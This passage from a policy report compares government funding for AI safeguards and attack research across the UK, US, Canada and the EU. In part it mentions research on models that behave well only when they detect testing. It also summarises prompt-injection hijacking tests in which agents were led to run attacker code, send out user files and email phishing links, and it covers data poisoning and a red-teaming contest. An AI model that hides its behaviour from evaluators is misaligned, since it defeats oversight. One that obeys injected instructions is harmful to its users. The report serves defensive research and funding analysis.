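The two programmes each funded about 7 per cent of applicants, but the alignment programme rejected a larger share at the shortlisting stage. About one in four shortlisted systemic projects received funding, compared with more than half of shortlisted alignment projects. Rejecting people early spares them the work of a full application, but it makes the decision depend more on a short form. It also gave AISI's own staff more influence over which ideas advanced.

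Staff also had little time to review applications. The UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* gives 10 September 2025 as the deadline and 17 September as the date for the first results. At 20 minutes each, 800 forms would take about 270 hours, or a full week for seven people. Staff may have had longer, since some applications would have arrived before the deadline and AISI may have missed its target.

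The original rules recommended four to six months for projects that AISI paid for directly, and six to 24 months in general. AISI did not apply the shorter period to every project. The ELLIS Institute (2026), a German research centre, announced two years of DSIT funding for a project that would employ five full-time researchers.

### How many of the 60 projects involve an attacker

Given the Alignment Project's scope, most of the 60 projects probably fall outside safeguards research, though some could fall within it. AISI told applicants that it would accept projects on new threats as well as defences, and that software or hardware security was eligible if linked to AI safety and security risks.

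AISI and the winners' universities have described six projects in enough detail to classify. None is mainly about misuse or jailbreaks, although two come close.

LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system called Scientist AI. One part tracks where web data came from and how far to trust it. Another part proposes hypotheses for a separate verifier to check, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can inspect the reasoning. Tracking sources might help the system resist prompt injection, but AISI does not mention attackers and presents the tracking as a way to separate fact from opinion and to avoid picking up bad behaviour from people's writing.

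The ELLIS Institute's project examines whether models can detect when someone is testing them. A model that behaves well only during tests would make any evaluation misleading, including a test of its safeguards. The project does not meet the definition of safeguards funding because the threat it studies is the model's own behaviour, but testers could use its results.

The other four projects are less directly related to the robustness of safeguards. Economists at Yale and MIT are applying the theory of incentives to AI, including what a system should remember or forget. Physicists at Stanford are trying to make the outcome of training more predictable. Stanford University's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes a mathematical model of how training could produce a dangerous system and a study of the data needed to capture people's honest preferences.

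Six projects are only a tenth of the total, and AISI chose three of them to show the range of its portfolio, so they are poor evidence about the other 54. A proper count would check whether each project on AISI's full list of awards includes experiments in which a person tries to defeat the system. Counting from titles alone would probably give too low a figure, because control research can be useful against attackers without mentioning them. For example, a monitor that stops an agent from deleting a company's backups can work whether the agent's own goals or a hidden instruction caused the attempt.

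### The foreign partners

The funders include the Canadian and Australian governments' AI safety institutes. Canada's took part from the start, along with CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that runs the institute's research programme. Australia's joined in February 2026. The British announcements give no separate amount for either country.

CIFAR (2026) announced that it would commit 1 million, presumably in Canadian dollars, which would be a little over £500,000. Amii (2026), an AI institute in Alberta, says that four Canadian researchers received project funding as part of the Alignment Project, and that two of its own were funded through CIFAR's programme. If the million covered all four, it would average 250,000 each.

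Canada therefore seems to have paid Canadian researchers directly after a joint selection, rather than through the UK. This lets governments share reviewers while keeping their own grant rules, and none has to explain to its taxpayers why it is supporting a foreign university. The disadvantage is that a project's nationality can decide whether it gets funded. A strong team from a country without a partner funder has to compete for whatever money is open to foreign applicants.

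It also makes it hard to tell how much of the programme is government funding. The £27 million comes from several companies, several philanthropies and public bodies in at least three countries. Only the public money could count as government funding for safeguards research, and AISI's announcements don't give the split. Subtracting OpenAI's £5.6 million leaves £21.4 million, but the public share must be lower because other private funders also contributed.

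### Whether developers should help pay

OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the total, enough for about 12 average-sized projects. Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services also support the programme.

The case for taking this money is strong for alignment research. Developers create the risk and will profit from any solution, so it seems fair that they pay part of the cost. Mia Glaese, a vice-president at OpenAI, said that no single organisation would solve the hardest problems alone and that independent teams should test different assumptions. If OpenAI had funded researchers directly, it would have chosen them. OpenAI said its money would not influence how AISI selects projects, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.

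Funders can still influence research without interfering with a particular grant. Researchers who hope for another award may avoid questions that would annoy a funder. AISI may do the same when it sets its priorities, especially as it already depends on OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their models. If a company paid for a fifth of the programme, AISI would want to avoid losing that money.

The Alignment Project told applicants that publishing restrictions would depend on who funded their grant, and that they should check with the funder before releasing results. Two teams in the same programme could therefore face different restrictions on reporting a weakness. Recipients own what they invent but must give the project a permanent, free licence that it can pass on to others. A company that funds the programme might benefit from such a licence, although the project does not say in its published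 answers who would get one.

Some of the advisers have interests in the outcome. Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and Sydney Levine works at Google DeepMind. Bengio is also on the advisory board, and his organisation, LawZero, won a grant. AISI said that it would consider conflicts of interest throughout the assessment, and the advisers may have had no part in choosing projects. The field is small, so experts with no such ties would be difficult to find. AISI would address most of the concern by publishing which advisers stepped aside from which decisions.

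The arguments for company money are much weaker for attack research than for mathematics. A company should not pay, through the grant, for a team's attempts to jailbreak its own model, or have any say over publication. It can reasonably ask for time to fix a weakness before publication. A mixed fund can handle this by using public money for attacks on commercial models and company money for general methods, as long as it publishes who paid for each project.

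### A second round that did not open

In February 2026 the government said that a second round would open that summer, and AISI's website still said so in March. But by mid-August the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although AISI expected to run other academic grants.

AISI did not explain the change there, but said the first round had awarded more than £27 million, about the same sum the government had described in February as available through the fund. On those figures, the first round had used up everything the coalition had raised, and a second would have needed new money. Staff time may also have been short.

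Researchers were among those who lost out. Unsuccessful applicants had been told they could revise their proposals for future rounds, and some may have spent the spring doing so. Safeguards researchers lost less, since few of their ideas would have fitted. They had already been without the Challenge Fund for a year.

### The Laboratory for AI Security Research

The government announced the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) at a NATO cyber defence conference in London on 25 November 2024. Its initial budget was £8.2 million from the Integrated Security Fund, which pays for national security work across government (LASR, 2024). Security World Market's *UK aims to stay one step ahead* describes the laboratory's funding model as "catalytic", meaning that the government pays first and invites industry to invest.

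Its partners include the University of Oxford, Queen's University Belfast, the Alan Turing Institute and Plexal, a company that runs innovation programmes. Plexal also lists as partners GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, the National Cyber Security Centre, the defence ministry's research laboratory and AISI. The group can draw on secret information about real attackers, which a university cannot get from a Challenge Fund grant.

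LASR aims to reduce security risks "to and from AI", such as someone tampering with an AI system that a hospital or an army relies on, or a hostile state using a model to write better malware. TechRadar's *UK Government reveals all on its new bid* says that the laboratory would explore vulnerabilities in AI tools and in the wider cyber ecosystem. The University of Oxford's *New national laboratory partnership for AI security research* mentions research on AI supply chains, meaning the models, data and software that an organisation gets from others. An attacker who poisons a popular dataset could affect everyone who trains a model on it.

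The minister who launched the laboratory spoke of an AI arms race and, according to *UK points LASR at AI-based threats to national security*, said Britain was watching Russia. AISI is also concerned with national security, but much of its published work on safeguards deals with customers, often novices with little money, who want forbidden help from a model. A state, by contrast, has professional hackers and years to work, may have an agent inside the supplier, and can train its own model.

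A defence that adds 30 days to a novice's work may be enough to make most novices give up, but a military intelligence service would wait. Against a state, defenders need to know whether they would notice an intrusion, how much damage one poisoned component could do, and how quickly they could replace it. Those questions mostly concern what AISI calls third-party attacks, where its published measurements are most limited, so LASR could fill a gap there.

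AISI and LASR also risk funding the same research twice. According to the report on the launch, AISI seemed to cover much of the same ground. AISI is one of LASR's partners, which should help if its staff compare LASR's plans with their own before writing a grant call. A sensible division would leave jailbreaks and open-weight safeguards to AISI and give LASR most of the work on poisoning and supply chains. The two would need to agree explicitly on who funds prompt injection research, because both fraudsters and foreign intelligence services could use the technique.

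The £8.2 million is an upper limit on how much of LASR's initial budget went to safeguards research, because the laboratory also helps companies turn inventions into products. Its research on how states use AI for hacking is also outside the definition unless it deals with safeguards. Some of the attack research may be secret, given who the partners are, but LASR could still publish how much it spends on research into attacks on AI systems without describing the attacks.

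## United States funding for safeguards and attack research

Britain's AISI both tests models and funds outside research on safeguards, while in the United States different agencies do these jobs. US CAISI tests models but does not appear to have ever run an open grant call on safeguards. Outside researchers get their money mainly from DARPA, which funds research for the military; IARPA, which does the same for the intelligence services; and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university science. Of these agencies' programmes, IARPA's BENGAL most clearly pays outsiders to work on the weaknesses of language models, though its budget does not appear to be public.

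DARPA and IARPA mainly want to protect the government's own AI from attacks by adversaries. Much of the research they fund would do little to stop a member of the public from getting a chatbot's help with a weapon.

### What US CAISI can pay for

US CAISI's agreements with developers give it access to models but provide no research funding. *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026), an article from the American National Standards Institute, describes the centre as industry's main contact in government for testing and collaborative research. A federal laboratory usually arranges such work through a cooperative research and development agreement, under which it may contribute staff and equipment but may not pay its partner. This works for testing a large company's model, but not for a university group that needs money for salaries while it builds a defence.

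NIST, the centre's parent, can also pay outsiders through contracts or cooperative agreements. A contract buys specified work, as DSIT's did from Pattern Labs. A cooperative agreement is a grant where agency staff take a substantial part in the research. AISI's Challenge Fund grants look rather like cooperative agreements, since they come with sponsors and regular progress meetings.

The centre's budget leaves little room for either. *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, a blog post from Granted, a company that helps people find grants, puts US CAISI's allocation for the 2026 financial year at $55 million. However, the post's breakdown lists only $10 million for running the centre, the same figure the Associated Press reported. A fund as large as AISI's £5 million Challenge Fund would use up about two-thirds of the $10 million. Granted also reports that NIST put $20 million into two AI centres,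 for manufacturing and for the cyber security of critical infrastructure, but neither is mainly about safeguards on AI models.

US CAISI has instead asked outsiders to share what they already know. In January 2026 it published a request for information on the security of AI agents, with comments due by 9 March (Federal Register, 2026). NIST said the answers would inform voluntary guidelines and the centre's own evaluations. A request like this is quick and cheap, but nobody will build a new defence to answer it. A company that sells agent security also has more reason to reply than an academic with half-finished results.

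NIST has announced an initiative on standards for AI agents, in which US CAISI will work with the NSF and other agencies, partly to advance research on agent security. The NSF has more money than CAISI and could fund research the centre needs, but no budget for the security research appears to be public.

### What the agent-hijacking tests found

US CAISI's best evidence about the research it needs comes from a prompt injection experiment described in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which it published in January 2025 and updated that December. US CAISI tested an agent running on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then one of the models most resistant to this kind of attack.

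The staff used AgentDojo, a public testing framework from ETH Zurich that simulates office work, travel booking, banking and Slack messaging. In each test, a user gives the agent an ordinary task, and the agent comes across a prompt injection, an attacker's instruction hidden in a file, email or web page. If the agent carries out that instruction, the attacker has hijacked it.

The strongest attack already in AgentDojo worked 11 per cent of the time. US CAISI and AISI red teamers then developed new attacks for this model on a random sample of the office tasks and tested them on other office tasks, where the best one worked 81 per cent of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, so a real attacker might not need to know much about the victim's set-up.

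On the 11 per cent figure alone, the agent would have seemed fairly safe. Both tests used the same model, and the results differed because people worked on attacking that model specifically. A funder that pays for a fixed set of attacks will therefore get misleadingly reassuring results once developers have trained their models against that set.

The staff also added three more serious harms to the framework: running an attacker's program on the user's computer, sending out the user's files in bulk, and emailing phishing links to everyone the user was due to meet. They frequently got the agent to do all three.

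Attackers can often try more than once, and across five hidden tasks the average success rate rose from 57 per cent on a single attempt to 80 per cent after 25 attempts. An attack with only a 10 per cent chance of working would succeed at least once in 25 independent attempts about 93 per cent of the time, so an average of 80 per cent suggests that the agent resisted almost every time in some scenarios. Research on why the agent resisted in those scenarios could help defenders as much as another successful attack.

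The average also doesn't reflect how much the five tasks differ in harm. One was to send a harmless email to a stranger, while another was to steal the user's five largest files, delete them and demand a ransom. The theft seldom worked, but it would do far more damage than the email. Getting the agent to run a malicious script was likely to work and dangerous, so a defence that stopped only that attack could be more useful than one that lowered the average.

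US CAISI identified testing defences against new attacks as important future work. It also published its improvements to AgentDojo, so universities can build on them without its funding.

The centre has since collected attacks on a much larger scale by running a contest with Gray Swan, one of AISI's contractors from 2024, and other partners (US CAISI, *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*). *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models without the user noticing. Every model failed at least once. The organisers shared the full set of attacks with both institutes.

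A competition brings in people who would never apply for a grant, and it tests many models under the same rules. It is less suited to producing defences, because participants score by breaking the models. US CAISI's contribution to the cost does not appear to be public, so the contest cannot be assigned a dollar amount of safeguards funding.

### The National Science Foundation's grants

A university group with an idea for a defence would normally apply to the NSF first. The NSF's closest programme by name was *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), which it ran with the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The call opened in February 2023, with deadlines that May and in January 2024.

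NSF announced awards of $10.9 million, which the trade news site ExecutiveGov reported as going to 11 projects, an average of almost $1 million each. Some of the money was private, because Open Philanthropy had recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme. The public share was $5.9 million if the whole grant went to these 11 projects, and higher if some of it was for the second deadline.

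Probably only a small part of this funding was for safeguards research. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* programme funded work on making systems robust to extreme events and monitoring them for unsafe behaviour. Extreme events, such as a snowstorm for a driverless car, need not involve an attacker. Two of the three projects that ExecutiveGov described were about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. The programme did cover generative AI, so a project on jailbreaks could have qualified. NSF has since archived the call and does not appear to have opened a direct successor that names language-model safeguards.

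Other NSF programmes also fund some relevant work. Help Net Security's *VERITAS project could change the way scientists secure AI* (2026) reports a three-year grant of $896,000 to a team led by Anita Nikolich at the University of Illinois. The grant came from a programme on the cyber security of research computing. The team worries about poisoned datasets and tampered models that give scientists plausible but wrong answers, which no virus scanner would detect.

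VERITAS will mostly apply existing precautions. Large scientific computing projects will document where their models and data came from. An "AI Assurance Engineer" at a national supercomputing centre will scan model files and check how much freedom each agent has. Students will practise finding poisoned data. This work should make attacks harder, though it may not produce a new defence. Searching for "safeguards" or "jailbreak" would not find grants like this.

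### SABER, the military's AI red team

DARPA pays contractors to attack the AI in military vehicles and drones. According to DARPA's *SABER*, the programme is meant to build a red team to test ground and air systems that the military could deploy within one to three years. An enemy might poison the training data, steal the model, or put a printed patch on an object so that a camera system misreads it.

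Researchers have known since at least 2014 that someone who controls an AI system's input can fool it. But DARPA points out that they have mostly shown this in laboratories, with complete control over the data and access to the model's inner workings. A patch that fools a camera in a laboratory may fail in rain, at 40 miles an hour, on a vehicle that also has laser sensors. The military therefore doesn't know which published attacks it should worry about.

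SABER tests this in field exercises lasting about a week. Some contractors develop attacks, another combines them into a toolkit, and a government team uses the toolkit against the vehicles. Depending on the test, the red team has anything from full access to the model to almost no information about it. DARPA measures how well the red team does, including how much computing it uses. AISI similarly moved from counting successful jailbreaks to measuring the effort behind them.

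DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) limits the programme to "discriminative" AI, which classifies things instead of generating text or pictures, so language models are excluded. DARPA also told bidders that SABER "is not interested in defense", although the red team will give feedback to the people running the vehicles. Focusing on attacks is defensible when nobody knows which ones work in the field, but it leaves someone else to fund the defences. AISI, by contrast, asked Pattern Labs for both attacks and protections.

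Three contracts are public, and each runs for about two years:

| Contractor | Value |
|---|---|
| BAE Systems | $3,888,370 |
| Lockheed Martin | Up to $4,699,075 |
| Kitware, a software company | $4 million |

The BAE figure comes from SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026), which reproduces the federal award notice. The Lockheed figure comes from HigherGov's *HR001126CE029*, a commercial copy of federal contract data, and the third comes from Kitware (2026). Kitware's announcement mentions techniques to protect systems against attacks, which fits poorly with DARPA's lack of interest in defence. The company may just prefer to describe attack research this way.

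The contracts total about $12.6 million, roughly three times the value of AISI's eight contracts of 2024. All of it counts as safeguards funding because the definition includes attacks on any AI system, but none of it is for language models. There may be further contracts. HigherGov records 51 bids for the BAE contract's solicitation, so DARPA had far more choice than DSIT did in its early direct awards.

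The rules favour defence contractors. Everyone at the field exercises needs a security clearance at Secret level or above, and the company leading a bid had to be able to store secret data before it won the contract. Foreign students could help only if they were permanent residents, and only with unclassified work. That would exclude much of a typical university AI laboratory. Contractors also need DARPA's approval to publish. No results appear to be public yet, and the BAE contract runs until January 2028.

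### BENGAL and the intelligence agencies

IARPA's BENGAL programme covers language models. Intelligence analysts want to use them to summarise large amounts of material in many languages, and IARPA wants to know what could go wrong. In its briefing for bidders, IARPA (2023) said the goal was for intelligence agencies to "work resiliently with imperfect models".

IARPA's BENGAL program covers three research topics. Safe information flow is the closest to AISI's concerns. The second topic, poisoned sources, also involves an attacker, such as a hostile state that could plant false reports for a model to read. The third is hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported answers, which falls outside safeguards funding because there is no attacker.

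A model's answers to ten harmless-looking questions about fuel deliveries, road closures and hotel bookings could together reveal a secret base, so the model needs to notice where the questions are leading. The same problem arises in monitoring for biological misuse when a user splits a forbidden request into innocent parts. IARPA also wants methods to make a model "unlearn" sensitive information, which could help developers of open-weight models if the information stayed unlearned after fine-tuning.

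The five lead organisations are Carnegie Mellon, Columbia, the University of Pennsylvania, the University of Southern California and IBM. They must deliver working software, which Los Alamos National Laboratory and any other testing partners will check. Other funders could copy this independent check without access to secret information.

BENGAL has been very slow. Proposals were due on 9 February 2024, and the two-year programme began nearly two years later, in 2026. AISI's Challenge Fund looked slow when an application could take 26 weeks. Proposed research on poisoned sources may still have been reasonably useful by 2026, but a proposal to defend against a particular jailbreak would probably have been useless.

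IARPA also changed its emphasis while bidders waited. *BENGAL* (2023) said that language models "enable malicious behavior" and listed biases among the problems to study. The statement of purpose in the current description no longer includes either point. The description still expresses interest in hazardous use by "potentially nefarious actors", but none of the three topics is specifically about that. No results appear to be public.

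### How the attacker changes the research

When someone misuses a chatbot, the attacker is the user. In a military or intelligence system, the user is a soldier or analyst whom the system is supposed to help, and the attacker is someone else. Funders should therefore support different work for the two cases.

| | Public misuse | Military vehicles | Intelligence analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A customer, or anyone with an open-weight model | An enemy force | A state that plants false reports, or a user piecing together secrets |
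| Harm | The model helps with a crime or a weapon | A vehicle fails on a mission | Analysts believe something false, or a secret gets out |
| Useful research | Monitors, jailbreak resistance, safeguards that survive retraining | Field trials of attacks on sensors and training data | Source checking, unlearning, monitors that follow a series of questions |
| Best measure | The attacker's time and money | Loss of performance in the field | Accuracy with poisoned sources, and secrets revealed |

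A public chatbot should refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, but an analyst studying another country's chemical weapons may need a model that answers. A military funder therefore has little reason to pay for better refusals and some reason to pay for their removal. The same funder would care a lot about protecting models from instructions hidden in captured documents. Hospitals and banks would also benefit from that research if the government shared it with them.

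The two kinds of funding are hardest to combine when it comes to secrecy. A defence against public misuse is most useful when every developer can read about it, but publishing a list of the adversarial patches that blind an army's drones would mostly help the enemy. US-funded research on data poisoning and prompt injection can therefore help the public a good deal if it is open, but hardly at all if it is classified.

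### AI Forge and the AI Action Plan

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 asked DARPA to lead a programme with the testing institute, US CAISI, and another funder, the NSF, "to advance AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness", according to DARPA's guide for applicants, *AI Forge* (2026). Interpretability is the study of why a model behaves as it does. Adversarial robustness covers any deliberate attack on a system, so it is broader than safeguards robustness.

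The agencies held a workshop in January 2026 with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 military and intelligence agencies. They launched the programme on 1 June, the date of the announcement DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026). Its research agenda has 15 challenges, five of them on adversarial robustness:

- training models that stay reliable when someone has poisoned their data;
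- defending a system against an attacker, possibly another AI, who keeps probing and adapting;
- keeping a group of AI agents working when an attacker controls some of them;
- protecting systems that go on learning after deployment;
- measuring robustness well enough to decide whether a system is fit to use.

The five challenges are sensible responses to the published tests. DARPA warns that a small, fixed number of malicious files can be enough to plant a hidden weakness, which agrees with AISI's finding that poisoning may be easier than people thought. The challenge on adaptive attackers addresses the problem US CAISI found in its agent-hijacking tests. But none of the five is about customers seeking help with a weapon. A defence that detects repeated probing might still catch them. None is about safeguards that survive retraining of open-weight models, either.

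DARPA argues that companies neglect these challenges because they offer no immediate profit. That is a good reason for public funding. However, eight of the companies helped decide which challenges to list, and they may have been less keen on research that would embarrass them.

First-round projects can receive up to $1.5 million, including overheads, for 12 months' work, according to *About AI Forge* by GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's online forum. That is more than five times the maximum from AISI's Challenge Fund, and computing is provided on top of this.

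Universities apply with a five-page summary. A council invites some teams to present their ideas in person or online, then picks the winners. Riverside Research, a non-profit organisation, signs a subcontract with each winning university. A new call should open about every six months, and DARPA plans to update the challenges equally often. This schedule suits the field much better than BENGAL's.

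Each university may submit only one proposal per round, on one challenge. The forum had 129 institutions in August 2026, so reviewers would read at most that many summaries, compared with more than 800 applications to the Alignment Project. The drawback is that each university chooses which proposal reviewers see. Carnegie Mellon, which has several strong AI security groups, can submit no more than a college with none, and a dean may favor conventional proposals over unusual ones.

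Only American universities and military academies can lead an AI Forge project, and the lead researcher must be a US citizen or permanent resident. Other foreign researchers can take part with approval. Unlike SABER, AI Forge is for fundamental research, and teams should release their results under permissive open-source licences, which makes the defences available to everyone. A team that develops a working attack would need an exception to this release policy.

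In August 2026, GovSignals listed no active projects or published results for the programme. DARPA's *AI Forge*, the programme's main page, mentioned no awards in October, 15 months after the Action Plan. By then, the plan's visible results on robustness were a research agenda and a way to apply for funding. DARPA may have made awards since.

A university that wanted to measure how long safeguards delay a novice would still have trouble finding an American funder. US CAISI has no grant call, SABER excludes language models, and BENGAL stopped taking proposals in 2024. The NSF might fund the work through its general programmes. AI Forge might also fund it under the challenge on measuring robustness, if the team could persuade a council of mostly military and intelligence agencies that the threat from novices using chatbots is their responsibility.

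## Funding in Canada, the European Union and Asia-Pacific

Canada and the European Union both pay outsiders to study the dangers of AI. Canada mostly gives grants to university researchers, and only two or three of its safety institute's published projects deal with attacks or safeguards. The European Commission enforces the EU's AI law, so it buys tests by contract and keeps some of them private. In Singapore, Japan, South Korea and Australia, it is hard to attribute any specific amount of funding to safeguards research.

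### Canada's two research streams

The Canadian government launched its AI Safety Institute on 12 November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. That is about C$10 million a year (a little over £5 million), less than a tenth of AISI's annual budget. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) lists disinformation, cyber security breaches and election interference as examples of misuse, but does not describe likely attackers or their skills.

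The Canadian AI Safety Institute is part of a ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, which divided the institute's research into two streams. CIFAR, the research organisation that also pays for Canada's part in the Alignment Project, funds projects that researchers propose. The National Research Council, a federal body, carries out projects that the government chooses, on subjects such as cyber security and national security (CIFAR, *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute*, 2024).

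Because the council is part of the government, only money it passed to outside researchers would count as safeguards funding. There appears to be no public list of such payments.

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada records a contribution of C$27 million to CIFAR from 8 November 2024 to 31 March 2029, just over half of the safety institute's original budget. The ministry expects the money to produce scientific knowledge, collaboration, advice for policymakers and trained researchers. It does not mention attacks or safeguards, so CIFAR could meet these terms without funding any safeguards research.

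The institute's budget is due to grow. In *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (June 2026), the Prime Minister of Canada promised to expand its capacity for "transparent evaluations" of AI models. The law firm Blakes, in its summary *Canada's AI for All Strategy*, says the government plans to invest another C$50 million, equal to the institute's original budget. The money is for technical research, model evaluations and monitoring of new risks, but Blakes does not say how much each will receive.

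### What CIFAR's grants paid for

CIFAR announced its first ten Catalyst Grants in June 2025. Each was worth C$100,000 for one year and could support up to two postdoctoral researchers (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). The grants were about the size of the smallest AISI Challenge Fund grants. A team paying two researchers would have had little left for other expenses.

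Gauthier Gidel's project at the Mila institute in Montreal is the closest to AISI's work on jailbreaks. He proposed an efficient, automated way to find weaknesses in language models, using methods from attacks on image-recognition systems. Developers could use it to test a model and improve its training. The work merits public funding because automated jailbreaks have already beaten the best-defended systems. The results would be most useful if the team also measured how much more computing power the attack needs after a model has been trained to resist it.

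Ebrahim Bagheri, Jian Tang and Benjamin Fung are working on knowledge graphs, which are collections of linked facts that search tools and chatbots can draw on. Someone who inserts false facts into a graph can mislead everyone whose chatbot relies on it. The team plans to build defences that detect such changes and limit their effects, and to develop ways to measure how well the defences work. The research addresses third-party attacks, on which AISI has published few measurements.

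Mijung Park's project is harder to classify. It covers image generators that produce sexual content and models that memorise private information, such as social security numbers, from their training data. Park plans to develop ways to remove the problematic data, which could help prevent misuse, particularly of open-weight models. But a model can also produce such material by accident, and Brooks does not mention a deliberate attacker.

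Gidel's and Bagheri's projects clearly count as safeguards research, and their funding totals C$200,000. Including Park's would raise the total to C$300,000. The other seven projects deal with subjects such as disinformation, oversight of coding assistants and accidents in automated chemistry laboratories. One of them, led by Yoshua Bengio, aims to produce a monitor for AI agents that might also stop some misuse, though its stated purpose is to make a model's reasoning more trustworthy.

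*A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports that CIFAR awarded C$2.4 million to 12 projects in 2025. Ten of these were Catalyst Grants, which totalled C$1 million. The rest may include the research networks that CIFAR launched that November to study fabricated evidence in courts and linguistic inequality. If none of the remaining C$1.4 million went to safeguards research, such research received between 8 and 13 per cent of the C$2.4 million.

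The second round moved further away from safeguards, and none of its eight projects is about jailbreaks. CIFAR's *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025) invited proposals led by researchers in the social sciences and humanities. The eight projects received a total of just over C$1 million (Davidson, 2026, *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*).

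One project, "Testing red-team safeguards against AI persuasion in democratic governance", tests whether a second AI system can protect people from biased information during public consultations, so it is less relevant to safeguards research than its title suggests. Another, on economic theory, comes closer to studying an attack. It looks at how communities could steer a model's behaviour through voting, and one of its concerns is that people might manipulate the process.

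Social scientists could have done useful safeguards research under this call. A trial of how long safeguards delay novices is largely an experiment on human behaviour, and psychologists know much more than most computer scientists about recruiting volunteers and keeping them motivated. CIFAR would have needed to suggest such a trial, since few psychologists are likely to know that this measurement is missing.

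By the end of March 2026, CIFAR had announced about C$4.4 million in awards, including C$1 million for the Alignment Project. This was 16 per cent of its C$27 million, and almost a third of the agreement's term had passed. Research programmes often start slowly, and some of the remaining money will pay for staff and events, but CIFAR probably has enough left to fund a call for technical research on safeguards. Ten grants of C$300,000 would use about a ninth of the original sum and give each team time to build a defence and have someone else attack it.

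### A larger grant from Canada's intelligence agency

The biggest Canadian grant that might count as safeguards research came from outside the institute. The Communications Security Establishment (CSE), Canada's signals intelligence agency, and the Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council (NSERC), which funds university science, gave C$5.6 million over four years to a group led by David Lie at the University of Toronto. The Government of Canada's *CSE and NSERC to fund research* (2024) says the group has 18 researchers at four universities. The grant is larger than all the awards CIFAR had announced by March 2026.

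It is unclear how much of the group's work concerns deliberate attacks. One goal is to train models without relying on "external, untrusted" models, which would help an agency that worries about a supplier poisoning the models it provides. The group will also work on making models robust, fair and interpretable, and on guidelines to help organisations comply with regulations, although the guidelines are not safeguards research.

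In the original call, NSERC described robustness mostly as coping with bad data, such as errors or examples unlike a model's training data. CSE said it would favour proposals on improving data quality. A model that handles random errors well may still fail when an attacker chooses the errors, so C$5.6 million is an upper limit on the funding for research on safeguard robustness.

The selection process is worth copying because it combined scientific review with the future user's judgment of how useful the research would be. Teams first sent a letter of no more than three pages, and invited teams then wrote full proposals. Outside scientists decided which proposals were good enough to fund, and CSE made the final choice, partly on how much the research would help its own operations. The process took nine months from the deadline for letters in October 2023 to the announcement in July 2024,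 which is slow for research on jailbreaks but more reasonable for a four-year grant.

CSE also combines open research with secret work. The grant pays only for unclassified research, but at least one lead researcher must be a Canadian citizen eligible for top-secret clearance and spend at least two weeks a year working at the agency in Ottawa. Some students must also work there for at least a semester. The team can learn about real threats there and choose better problems to study in the open. However, foreign researchers, who make up much of many AI laboratories, cannot take part in the secret work.

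NSERC publishes the award as one line in a table, with the researcher, title, university and amount. The entry gives readers enough information to find the grant and follow its results without revealing anything about the secret work.

### The European Union's tender

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission powers that AISI and US CAISI lack. The Commission's AI Office can monitor developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind most chatbots, and evaluate whether the models comply with the law. The Commission can then ask a developer to reduce a risk or restrict a model's availability. It sought contractors to help with this work in a tender notice titled *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

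The tender was worth €9,080,000 across six lots, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* reported that the money came from the Digital Europe Programme and that bids were due by 25 August 2025. A forum post, *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, gives values for the first four lots, which leaves €2.28 million of the total for the other two. These values predate the award, so the final prices may differ.

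| Lot | Subject | Value in the tender | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8 million | A consortium led by FAR.AI |
| 2 | Cyber-attacks | €2 million | None found |
| 3 | Loss of human control | €1.8 million | None found |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | Lead contractor not found; FAR.AI is a subcontractor |
| 5 | Risks to society | €2.28 million, shared with Lot 6 | Technopolis Group |
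| 6 | Software for testing AI agents | Shared with Lot 5 | None found |

FAR.AI, which published the comparison of jailbreaking costs for four named models, announced in February 2026 that it had been selected to lead the Lot 1 consortium. Its partners are SaferAI and SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and three other organisations are subcontractors. The project will last three years, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). Technopolis Group announced that it had been selected for the work on risks to society.

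The six organisations on Lot 1 share €1.8 million over three years, which is €600,000 a year, or €100,000 each if split evenly. That would barely pay for one experienced researcher per organisation, and they have to write threat models, build tests, attack new models and brief the Commission. A large study of how much AI helps novices could use up a year's budget.

Several of these organisations also work for other governments. SecureBio (2026) had an earlier contract with US CAISI for biological evaluations, and SaferAI reviewed AISI's methods of assessing risk. A supplier with several government clients can reuse what it has learned and may help them reach comparable results. But if the supplier overlooks a method of attack, all of its clients may too. Governments may also pay for the same test more than once unless they compare contracts before signing.

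### How enforcement changes the research

AISI can report a weakness to a developer as soon as a red teamer finds it. The Commission may need to do more, because a developer told to restrict a profitable model has a strong reason to dispute the evidence. It might argue that the attack was unrealistic, that the graders were inconsistent, or that the Commission tested a version no longer on sale.

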